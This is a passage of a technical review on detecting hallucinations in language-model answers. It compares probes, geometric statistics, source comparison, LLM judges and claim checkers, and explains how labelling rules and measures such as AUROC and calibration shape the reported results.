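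Even an accurate probe may add little to a detector built without one. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a detector from the prompt, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, then added a probe. On a task in which models had to name entries in two cybersecurity catalogues, the probe raised AUROC by about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, since the names alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models. On multiple-choice questions, the gain for a Llama model was 0.039. A developer deciding whether to add a probe needs to know this gain more than the probe's score on its own.

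### Geometric statistics

Some detectors apply a fixed formula to a model's internal states, with no labels and no training. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three of these. One is the hidden score,

HS = (1/m) log det(H Hᵀ)

where m is the number of tokens and H is a matrix with one row of activations per token. The determinant grows with the volume that the token vectors span, so the score is higher when they point in more varied directions. Matrix entropy measures spread in a similar way, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. Higher values are supposed to indicate a hallucination.

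To find out what affects the statistics, Yeats and colleagues used a template to generate questions and answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence. One correct answer was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and they made it wrong by adding a whole number to 2438. They fed the finished text to Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and computed the statistics at each layer. This method gives exact control over the errors, but the model did not make them itself, and its internal states might differ when it does.

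For the largest errors, the best statistic reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. These figures are high partly because Yeats and colleagues report the best of the model's 32 layers for each one. The hidden score and matrix entropy tied for first in mathematics, and the attention score was best in history and counting. When they pooled the subjects, no statistic exceeded 0.60, because typical values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A single threshold for a general chatbot would therefore partly sort answers by subject rather than by correctness.

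The statistics also responded to changes that have nothing to do with whether the number is right. These are the AUROCs for the pooled subjects, again at the best layer:

| Change to a correct answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (largest errors) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
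| Hedged, for example with "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three were better at detecting an irrelevant answer than a wrong one. Nearly all the self-contradictory answers got safer hidden and attention scores than the correct ones. Adding "probably" to a correct answer tended to raise its risk score, so a user who treats the score as a measure of error would penalise a model for expressing doubt.

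Yeats and colleagues largely fixed the problem of pooling by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, recomputed the statistic for each copy, and measured how far the original's statistic lay from the copies' average. For the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. In the Noether example, the method would compare 1884 with 1879, 1882, 1883, 1885, 1886 and 1889. That might expose the error if the model's internal states favour 1882, but probably not if the model has stored 1884. The method also needs a program that can find the answer in the text and produce sensible alternatives, which is easy for a year and much harder for a paragraph of advice.

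### Why false examples matter in theory

SAPLMA was trained on false sentences as well as true ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that hallucination detection is possible when a detector is also given false statements labelled as false. A detector given only true statements usually cannot determine whether a model ever produces a false one, because a statement missing from its examples may be false or may not have come up yet.

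A detector that sees only true statements can fail, as a small example shows. Each statement has the form "this number has at least n decimal places", and the number may have any finite count of decimal places from one up, or its decimals may never end. A model asserts the statement for every n, so it hallucinates unless the decimals never end. The detector first receives the true statement "at least 1" over and over. If the number has exactly one decimal place, this is the only true statement, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. When it does, the input switches to "at least 2" until the detector reports a hallucination again, then to "at least 3", and so on. The full sequence includes every statement, so it describes a number whose decimals never end. The model was therefore right, but the detector reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

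In the formal version, X is a countable set of statements and L₁, L₂, … are possible worlds, each consisting of the statements true in it. One of them, K, is the actual world. G is the set of statements the model produces, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives the members of K one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. At each step it may make finitely many queries about whether a statement belongs to G or to a given Lᵢ. It then outputs d = 1 for "no hallucination" or d = 0 for "hallucination". It succeeds if, for every choice of K, G and order, there is some step after which d is always correct.

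The theorem is that such a detector exists if and only if the collection of worlds is "identifiable in the limit", meaning that an algorithm shown the same true statements can eventually settle on K and never change its guess. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that these collections are exactly those in which each Lᵢ has a finite subset Tᵢ such that no Lⱼ containing Tᵢ is a proper subset of Lᵢ. Few collections meet this condition. The world of never-ending decimals has no such subset, because any finite set of its statements has a largest n, and those statements are also true of a number with exactly n decimal places.

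The proof converts an algorithm that identifies K into a hallucination detector, and vice versa. The detector checks the model's statements against the identifier's current guess. In the other direction, the identifier treats every candidate world as a model's output. It discards candidates that lack a statement it has already seen, which removes worlds that omit a truth. It then discards those the detector flags as hallucinating, which removes worlds that contain all of K and something false. Finally, it picks the first candidate left.

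With labelled false examples, the proof is short. The detector eventually receives every statement in X, marked true or false, and reports a hallucination once it finds a false one in G. This works for any countable collection of worlds.

The theorem covers a model's entire output, without prompts, and treats a single false statement as failure. It assumes error-free examples and statements that are definitely true or false, and it puts no limit on computing time. The detector only has to succeed "in the limit", so it doesn't have to identify when its verdict has become reliable.

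Karbasi and colleagues argue that a negative result under such favourable conditions strongly suggests that detection will be even harder in practice. This follows if a detector must eventually be right about every model in every possible world, but not if it is held to a lower standard. A detector that catches 75% of false answers and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones falls far short of the theorem's standard but can still save a reviewer a great deal of time. The positive result also does not guarantee that a probe trained on 6,084 labelled sentences will work on the next one, because the proof assumes that every false statement appears with its label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, whether some labels can be wrong, and whether it is easier to detect only that hallucinations exceed a certain share.

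### Comparing an answer with a source

Source comparison checks the answer against a text it should rest on, so it measures faithfulness. One approach converts the answer and each source passage into vectors called embeddings, which lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The risk score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any passage (the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way). A wrong year may barely affect this score, because "Noether was born in 1884" and "Noether was born in 1882" have nearly the same words and their embeddings will probably be close.

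Entailment is a stricter test, in which a language model trained for the purpose estimates the probability that a passage implies a sentence. A detector can use the best-supporting passage for each sentence, then subtract the lowest sentence probability from 1 to get the answer's risk score. If an answer has three sentences with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, its risk score is 0.80. If a passage gives 1882 and a sentence gives 1884, the probability should be low, provided the entailment model distinguishes the two numbers.

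Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, averaged an embedding score, an entailment score and a word-level similarity score, and tested the average on four datasets. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold low enough to flag about 95% of answers known to be hallucinated.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinated answers flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
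| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Outputs of six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Plausible wrong answers from ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The same method had a false-positive rate of 0% on one dataset and 100% on another. The swapped answers in Natural Questions were easy to spot, with an average score of 0.49 against 0.11 for sound answers. On HaluEval the averages were 0.33 and 0.30, so the threshold had to drop to 0.06 to catch most of the hallucinations. At that threshold the method flagged every sound answer, and the only answers it left unflagged were hallucinated. The WikiBio figure is less certain than the others because only about 8% of its 238 texts were sound.

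Sinha also tested the scores separately on HaluEval. Embeddings alone and entailment alone each flagged all the sound answers, and a larger commercial embedding model did no better. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57%, so the choice of entailment method seems to matter, though this is still too many for most uses. Sinha concludes that similarity of meaning cannot reveal a plausible factual error. The embedding results support this well, at least at thresholds that catch most errors. Testing only on swapped answers would not have revealed this weakness.

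### Language models as judges

Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini the HaluEval documents and answers and told it to reply with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". This judge caught 67% of the hallucinated answers, well below the 95% target for the other methods, but it wrongly flagged only 7% of sound ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same 67% would still flag about 78% of sound answers, so the judge was clearly better.

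Many judges are given only a question and an answer, with no document, so they have to rely on what they learned in training. That can be enough when the judge is much stronger than the model it grades. Azaria and Mitchell had GPT-4 label the sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, and its labels matched the human ones 84% of the time, compared with at most 71% for their probe. But a judge that has learned the wrong birth year for Noether, 1884, will approve that answer, so its approval adds no evidence about when she was born.

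*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives them high token probability. When both are true, agreement and token-probability scores miss the error, and only a judge with independent training could detect it. On trivia answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o as judge reached an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.810 for the best agreement score. On GPT-4o's own answers, the best of four judges reached 0.651, about the same as agreement at 0.653, so a judge's advantage may shrink as the answering model improves. On unanswerable questions, the best judges scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Chauhan suggests that models which invent answers to such questions should decline them before any detector scores the reply.

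Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when each model was more accurate. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share misconceptions that weaker ones would not.

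Some judges return a probability instead of a label. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that this does not make their confidence reliable, and that combining several judges helps only when their errors differ. If three judges all learned the same wrong date, such as 1884, all three will accept it.

### Checking claims one by one

A claim checker splits an answer into claims and compares each with retrieved documents, which provide evidence that a judge without a document lacks. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore (2023) was the first method to check long texts this way. FActScore reports the share of an answer's claims that a reference such as Wikipedia supports, so an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.90. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute and checks them against web search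 results.

Claim checkers come closest of all these detectors to a fact-check, provided they record their steps. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can then look for the step that went wrong.

The first step is to split the text into separate claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a prime minister's $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%, which are two claims that need different evidence. A splitter can miss one of them, or drop the context that shows which country and year the figures refer to. If the sentence had also said, falsely, that unemployment fell because of the stimulus, the splitter could produce the two true claims and lose the false causal one.

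The score also depends on how finely a program splits an answer into claims. Suppose an answer contains one false sentence and one true sentence. If the program treats each sentence as one claim, the answer scores 0.50. If it splits the true sentence into four claims, the same answer scores 0.80. To reduce this instability, ElementCheck checks factual elements within each sentence and relies less on full splitting.

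Researchers can grade the splitting separately. *EAVer* (2026) compares the program's claims with a reference list and computes an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims in the two lists. If the reference has 10 claims, the program produces 12 and 8 of them match, the score is 16/22, or about 0.73. Missed claims and surplus claims both lower the score. A program that matches claims by their wording may also reject a good paraphrase. CREDENCE warns that word-overlap scoring doesn't give proper credit for paraphrases such as "X is big" and "X is large".

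The program next searches for sources. If it finds none, it may mark a true but obscure claim as unsupported. It may find a page about another person with the same name, or an old page with outdated figures. It may also find several websites that copied 1884 from one another, which would look like strong support.

A judge model can be wrong even when it has the right document. Sinha's judge had the document in every case, yet it missed a third of the hallucinated answers and had a false-positive rate of 7%. If that rate applied independently to each claim in an answer with 20 sound claims, the judge would wrongly reject at least one claim in about 77% of such answers. The 7% was measured on whole answers in one dataset, so it is only a rough guide to the rate for single claims.

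Searching for every claim is also expensive. FActScore and VeriScore check claims independently, so they may repeat nearly the same search, whereas EAVer groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. EAVer also uses confidence to decide which claims to search for and which to verify directly. Skipping searches saves money, but the judge then assesses those claims without new evidence, and a confidently held error such as 1884 is likely to be among them.

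## The labels that stand in for truth

The AUROCs and false-positive rates in the previous sections depend on labels that mark each answer as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". In most question-answering benchmarks, a program assigns these labels. Researchers have a language model answer questions that come with short reference answers, and the program applies a rule that compares each answer with its reference. The detector does not receive the reference. Researchers grade it by how well its scores match the labels, as if the labels were always correct.

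### From a reference answer to a label

Many papers compare the two texts with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that Chin-Yew Lin designed in 2004 for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has m words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, the usual version of the score is

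F1 = 2m / (a + r)

An answer counts as hallucinated if its score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the reference for Emmy Noether's birth year is "1882". The reply "1882" scores 2/2, or 1. The reply "Emmy Noether was born in 1882" has six words and scores 2/7, or about 0.29, so it counts as hallucinated. At this threshold, so does every correct answer of six words or more when the reference is one word.

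Labeling rules differ from paper to paper. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) lists papers that use ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, others that use 0.5, and some that use embedding similarity instead. Newer papers often use an LLM judge, but not always for every dataset. For example, *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a word-overlap threshold for one dataset and asks DeepSeek-V3 whether the answer means the same as an expected answer for three others.

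Researchers also disagree about how to label refusals. *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, while *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts them as hallucinations. In one of the latter paper's tests, a Llama model refused 924 of 4,150 questions, so this choice determined 22% of the labels.

### Two rules for the same answer

Valjakka and colleagues state two labelling rules that often share a name. Let R be the reference and c any claim in the answer.

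- Faithfulness rule: the answer is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one c.
- Factual-correctness rule: the answer is hallucinated if R contradicts at least one c, or if at least one c is a specific, checkable detail, such as a date or a name, that is false.

The first rule treats a missing detail as an error, and the second does not. Here is how they label four answers when the reference is "1882":

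| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| 1882, in Erlangen | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| 1882, in Berlin | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 1884 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Noether was born in Erlangen, so the second answer is entirely true, but a reference that contains only a year doesn't support the birthplace. A detector that gives this answer a low risk score counts as wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

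The faithfulness rule makes sense when the answer is supposed to rest on a supplied document. Valjakka and colleagues object to it only for open questions, where the reference is a short answer key that was never meant to contain every true thing a model might add. Some benchmarks don't make clear which rule they use. *OpenHalDet* (2026) marks an answer as correct if it matches an acceptable reference and as hallucinated if it introduces unsupported content. The answer "1882, in Erlangen" meets both criteria, because it matches the reference and adds a detail the reference doesn't support.

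### What happens when only the rule changes

To measure the difference, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and the popular misconceptions of TruthfulQA. Three small open models answered each question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled them all by the factual-correctness rule, starting from the reference and searching the web when the reference was not enough, and marked 401 as hallucinated and 499 as sound.

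A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the study reports Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 0.5, so kappa is about 0.403/0.5, or 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

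Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another gave the factual-correctness rule and stated that a claim does not contradict the reference just because it is missing from it. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B's answers, 147 of which the annotator had marked as sound.

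| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Sound answers labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 144, then 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 | 117, then 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 0.60 | 72, then 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 28, then 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 60, then 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 89, then 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 65, then 2 |

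With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated, including all but three of the sound ones. A benchmark built on those labels could hardly test a detector. Yet GPT-5.4 was arguably following its instructions, since nearly every full-sentence answer contains something that a short reference lacks. Claude Opus 4.7 gave labels much closer to the annotator's with the same prompt. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why, but the contrast shows that choosing a strong judge does not determine which rule it will apply.

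The exception is Llama-3-8B, which labelled almost every answer as sound when given the factual prompt and missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated ones. It had passed a check on six simple cases but could not reliably apply the rule to real answers.

The two prompts also differed in layout, because the factual one included a step-by-step decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues therefore tested each rule with each layout, using GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers. Under the faithfulness rule, kappa was 0.409 with the short layout and 0.305 with the decision tree. Under the factual rule, it was 0.714 and 0.739. So the rule explains nearly all of the improvement for GPT-5-mini. Nobody ran this control on GPT-5.4, so the layout may explain some of its increase from 0.02 to 0.62, though probably not much.

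The annotators used the factual-correctness rule, so we should expect a judge given the same rule to agree with them more. Annotators who applied the faithfulness rule might well have agreed better with the other prompt, but the study did not collect such labels. Comparing the judge's labels under the two rules does not depend on the annotators. Changing the rule changed GPT-5-mini's label on 30% of the answers with the short layout and on 34% with the decision tree, while changing the layout under the factual rule changed only 4%. Two benchmarks could therefore use the same questions, answers and judge, both call their labels "hallucination", and still disagree on about a third of the answers.

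The study also tested an entailment model, which marked an answer as hallucinated unless the reference implied it with a probability of at least 0.5. This is a strict version of the faithfulness rule. The reference "1882" does not imply "Emmy Noether was born in 1882 in Erlangen", so the rule rejects that answer even though it is correct. The entailment model wrongly marked 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated. False positives made up 98% to 99% of its errors, depending on which model had written the answers, and its kappa never exceeded 0.06. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40, still well below that of the better judges.

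If added details cause these false positives, deleting the details should prevent many of the errors. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had marked as sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria, which is true but wasn't asked. After a human check, 138 pairs remained. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, marked 73 of the original answers as hallucinated but only 32 of the shortened ones. Forty-five labels changed from hallucinated to sound, and four changed the other way. Added details therefore caused more than half of the false positives, but not all of them.

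The main comparisons rely on one annotator's labels, and nobody adjudicated the doubtful cases. A second annotator disagreed with the first on about one answer in ten, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The study also covers only English questions with short references, answered by small models.

Another problem is that a length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on truncated ones. The second annotator's kappa on complete answers was 0.83, so a good judge with the right rule does nearly as well as a second person when the answer is short and complete.

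### What word overlap misses

Janiak and colleagues checked ROUGE-L's labels against the judgments of three annotators, who graded 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to real Google search questions. The annotators considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked when used as a judge. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. But Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably look better on a random sample.

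Length caused the most errors. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813. The reference was only "1813", so the answer scored about 0.15. ROUGE-L also gives no credit for synonyms, such as "elevation" for "relief" in a question about topographic maps. The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer shares words with the reference. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and passes a threshold of 0.3, even though the question asks for the number.

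Lowering the threshold does not solve this. In the tests by Valjakka and colleagues, the ROUGE-L thresholds whose labels best matched the annotator's were between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the usual 0.3. Even at those thresholds, ROUGE-L missed about half of the hallucinated answers.

These errors can badly distort a model's apparent quality. Mistral-7B's answers to the search questions were 7.8% correct by ROUGE-L labels and 39.0% correct by the judge's labels.

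### How the labels change a detector's rank

The labels also change which detector looks best. These are AUROCs for the same Mistral answers to the search questions:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

eRank and Eigenscore are geometric statistics computed from a model's internal states. By ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in an answer beats every other method in the table, and semantic entropy comes last. By the judge's labels, semantic entropy comes first. Janiak and colleagues report the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure. Measured against the original 0.852, it is 31%. Nor do all scores fall. On trivia questions answered by a Llama model, semantic entropy rose from 0.769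 to 0.832 when the judge supplied the labels.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some detectors gain more than others. A detector that uses the probability of the whole answer multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. Each is below 1, so a longer answer usually gets a lower probability and looks more suspect. ROUGE-L also gives longer answers lower scores, so the detector and the label agree partly because both respond to length.

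Label errors do much less harm when they have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, s the share of answers labelled sound that really are sound, and h the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. If the label errors are independent of the score among truly sound answers and among truly hallucinated ones, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

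measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(s + h − 1)

With A = 0.80 and s = h = 0.90, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a large enough test still ranks the detectors correctly if s + h is greater than 1.

If the errors depend on something the detector also uses, that protection disappears. Suppose the length of an answer is unrelated to its truth, and a rule labels the longer half of the answers as hallucinated. A detector that only counts words would then have a measured AUROC of 1 and a true AUROC of 0.5. Santilli and colleagues warn that length is only one possible shared influence. Rare words, for instance, could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference.

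The tests covered four models, four datasets and seven kinds of labelling rule. Length had a rank correlation of about −0.6 with ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3, and about 0 with an LLM judge's labels. Detectors based only on length did well with word-overlap labels but ranked last with the judge's labels.

Janiak and colleagues found length more useful, even with labels from a judge. When Mistral's prompt included five sample questions and answers, the average length of ten replies had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets, higher than perplexity (0.635) and Eigenscore (0.694) but lower than semantic entropy (0.732). The prompts may explain the difference between the two studies. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief, complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible, so long replies to questions the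 model could not answer would stand out. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer.

In either case, a paper that introduces a detector should report how well answer length alone predicts the same labels. A detector that predicts them only slightly better than a word count may be doing little more than measuring length, using more computation.

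### What "accurate" means

Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic measure does not guarantee better labels. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hallucination measure on the outputs of 37 language models and found only weak correlations between them. A classifier trained on dialogue had an F1 score against human labels of 0.83 on one dialogue dataset and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 as judge was the most consistent, with F1 scores from 0.66 to 0.84. Agreement between measures can also mislead, since on two datasets a pair of measures appeared to agree largely because both marked every answer as hallucinated.

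When a paper calls a detector "90% accurate", the detector's flags matched the labels on 90% of the answers. If one label in ten is wrong, a detector that was right about every answer would score 90%. A detector that scored 95% would have to repeat at least half of the label errors, so it would score higher despite making more mistakes. "Accurate" therefore has a definite meaning only when the labelling rule, the labeller and the set of answers are specified. *OpenHalDet* acknowledges this, describing its automatic labels as a consistent protocol rather than a final human judgement of factuality.

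### Do human labels solve the problem?

Having people do the labelling avoids the worst errors of word overlap, and nobody could have measured those errors without human labels. But people also need a rule for labelling, and it may not be the one a reader assumes.

Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. The graders agreed closely, with kappas of 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs, and an LLM judge agreed with them almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85. But the graders were told to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference, to accept extra detail that did not contradict it, and to ignore their own knowledge. If the reference is "1882", all four should therefore pass "1882, in Berlin" even when the place is wrong. They should also pass a wrong year if the reference gives the same one. The high agreement shows that the graders applied the same rule, but it doesn't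 show that the answers they passed were true.

Some material is also hard for people to judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark in which annotators checked answers sentence by sentence against long source texts. Its creators removed unreliable workers, used three annotators per answer and took the majority label, yet they still suspect that the texts' length made the task particularly difficult. A majority vote corrects occasional slips, but not if most of the annotators overlook the same passage.

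The practical compromise is to have a judge label the full set and people check a sample. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, did this with GPT-4. Three experts labelled 200 examples, and the judge matched their consensus on 97% of them. This is good evidence for that study's labels, but it doesn't transfer to another task or prompt, as GPT-5.4's two kappas show. The people who check the sample must also apply the rule that the benchmark is supposed to measure, because a judge that matched Santilli's graders on every answer would still accept the Berlin answer.

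## Measures of detection quality and how far they carry over

Researchers use several measures to compare a detector's scores with the labels in a labeled test set. AUROC measures how well the scores rank hallucinated answers above sound ones. Precision-recall area measures how few sound answers appear near the top of that ranking, and calibration error measures how far the scores differ from observed error rates. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another, and a good result on one dataset may not hold on the next.

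### AUROC by hand

Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two hallucinated ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three sound ones get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. AUROC compares each hallucinated answer with each sound one, which makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three sound scores, and the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.5. The detector therefore orders 5 of the 6 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

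The full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", refers to another way of getting the same number. Lower the threshold step by step and record what happens:

| Threshold | Scores flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
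| 0.05 | All five | 1 | 1 |

The curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate has a height of 1/2 for rates below 1/3 and a height of 1 for rates above it. The area under the curve is 1/6 + 2/3, which is again 5/6.

If every score is divided by ten, the hallucinated answers get 0.09 and 0.04, and the sound ones get 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Every pair keeps its order, so AUROC is still 0.83. Squaring the scores, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves their order, wouldn't change it either. AUROC therefore doesn't show what a score of 0.9 means for one answer, because the same detector could have returned 0.09 or 0.81 for that answer and had the same AUROC. It also doesn't show where to set the threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 that worked before the division would flag nothing after it.

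For a detector that outputs only yes or no, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A detector that flags 75% of hallucinated answers and leaves 85% of sound ones unflagged has an AUROC of 0.80.

### Precision-recall area

Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A common way to estimate the area under the curve is to rank the answers from highest to lowest score, compute the precision at each hallucinated answer, and average those values.

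In the example, the answer at 0.9 comes first, so precision there is 1/1. The other hallucinated answer, at 0.4, comes third, after one sound answer, so precision there is 2/3. The average of the two is 0.83, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence.

The two measures differ if each sound answer appears ten times in the test set, so that 2 of 32 answers are hallucinated. AUROC doesn't change, because the detector still orders the same share of pairs correctly, now 50 of 60. But ten sound answers now rank between the two hallucinated ones, so precision at the second hallucinated answer is 2/12, and average precision falls to 0.58. In a large test set, guessing would give a precision-recall area about equal to the prevalence of hallucinations, so 0.58 would be poor if half the answers were hallucinated and very good if 6% were.

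*PARALLAX* uses AUROC as its main measure partly because its datasets differ widely in their share of hallucinated answers, which does not affect AUROC. This makes AUROC a sensible choice for comparing datasets. Precision is more useful to a reviewer with a list of flagged answers, provided that hallucinations were about as common in the test set as in the reviewer's own material.

### Calibration error

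A calibrated score matches observed error frequencies. If a detector gives 100 answers a score of 0.2, about 20 of them should be hallucinated. To measure how far a detector falls short, researchers sort the answers into bins by score and compute

calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |observed rate − average score|

where n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total, and the sum runs over the bins. Suppose 60 answers score 0.1 and 12 of them (20%) are hallucinated, while 40 answers score 0.8 and 20 of them (50%) are hallucinated. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.18.

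A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless for telling hallucinated answers from the others. If a detector gave all five answers in the earlier example a score of 0.4, its calibration error would be 0, because two of the five are hallucinated. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested calibration on 600 answers. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. One detector scored the disagreement among five replies to the same question. Cherif sorted the answers by this score and split them into eight bins of 75. In the least consistent bin, 73% of the answers were hallucinated, compared with 36% in the most consistent bin. The rate rose and fell across the bins in between.

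The score was therefore informative, but it was not a reliable estimate of probability. In the most consistent bin, the average risk score was about 0.07, which would suggest about 5 hallucinated answers out of 75, but there were 27.

Even the overall trend may owe a good deal to the mix of questions. The models hallucinated on 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, 74% of those from Natural Questions and 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These rates imply that a rule which ranked answers only by the dataset they came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91. None of the six detectors did better than 0.69:

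| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Disagreement among five replies | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| LLM judge (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval plus entailment (reversed) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy had by far the best calibration but barely ranked answers better than chance. Three of the detectors gave sound answers slightly higher risk scores than hallucinated ones, so Cherif replaced each of their scores s with 1 − s. Semantic entropy was one of the three because the small models tended to repeat one misconception when they were wrong and to vary their answers when they were right. Someone who runs a detector on unlabelled answers can't know that its scores need reversing. The reversal also affects calibration, although Cherif writes that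 it doesn't. It turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so semantic entropy's calibration figure of 0.083 depends on it. Reversal also turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, which lowered the retrieval-based detector's AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454.

Results for individual combinations of detector, model and dataset ranged from 0.307 to 0.915. Both extremes came from TruthfulQA, where the four models together gave only 14 sound answers out of 200. Each model's result there therefore depends on only three or four sound answers on average, and changing one label could change it substantially.

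### A result belongs to a detector and a benchmark

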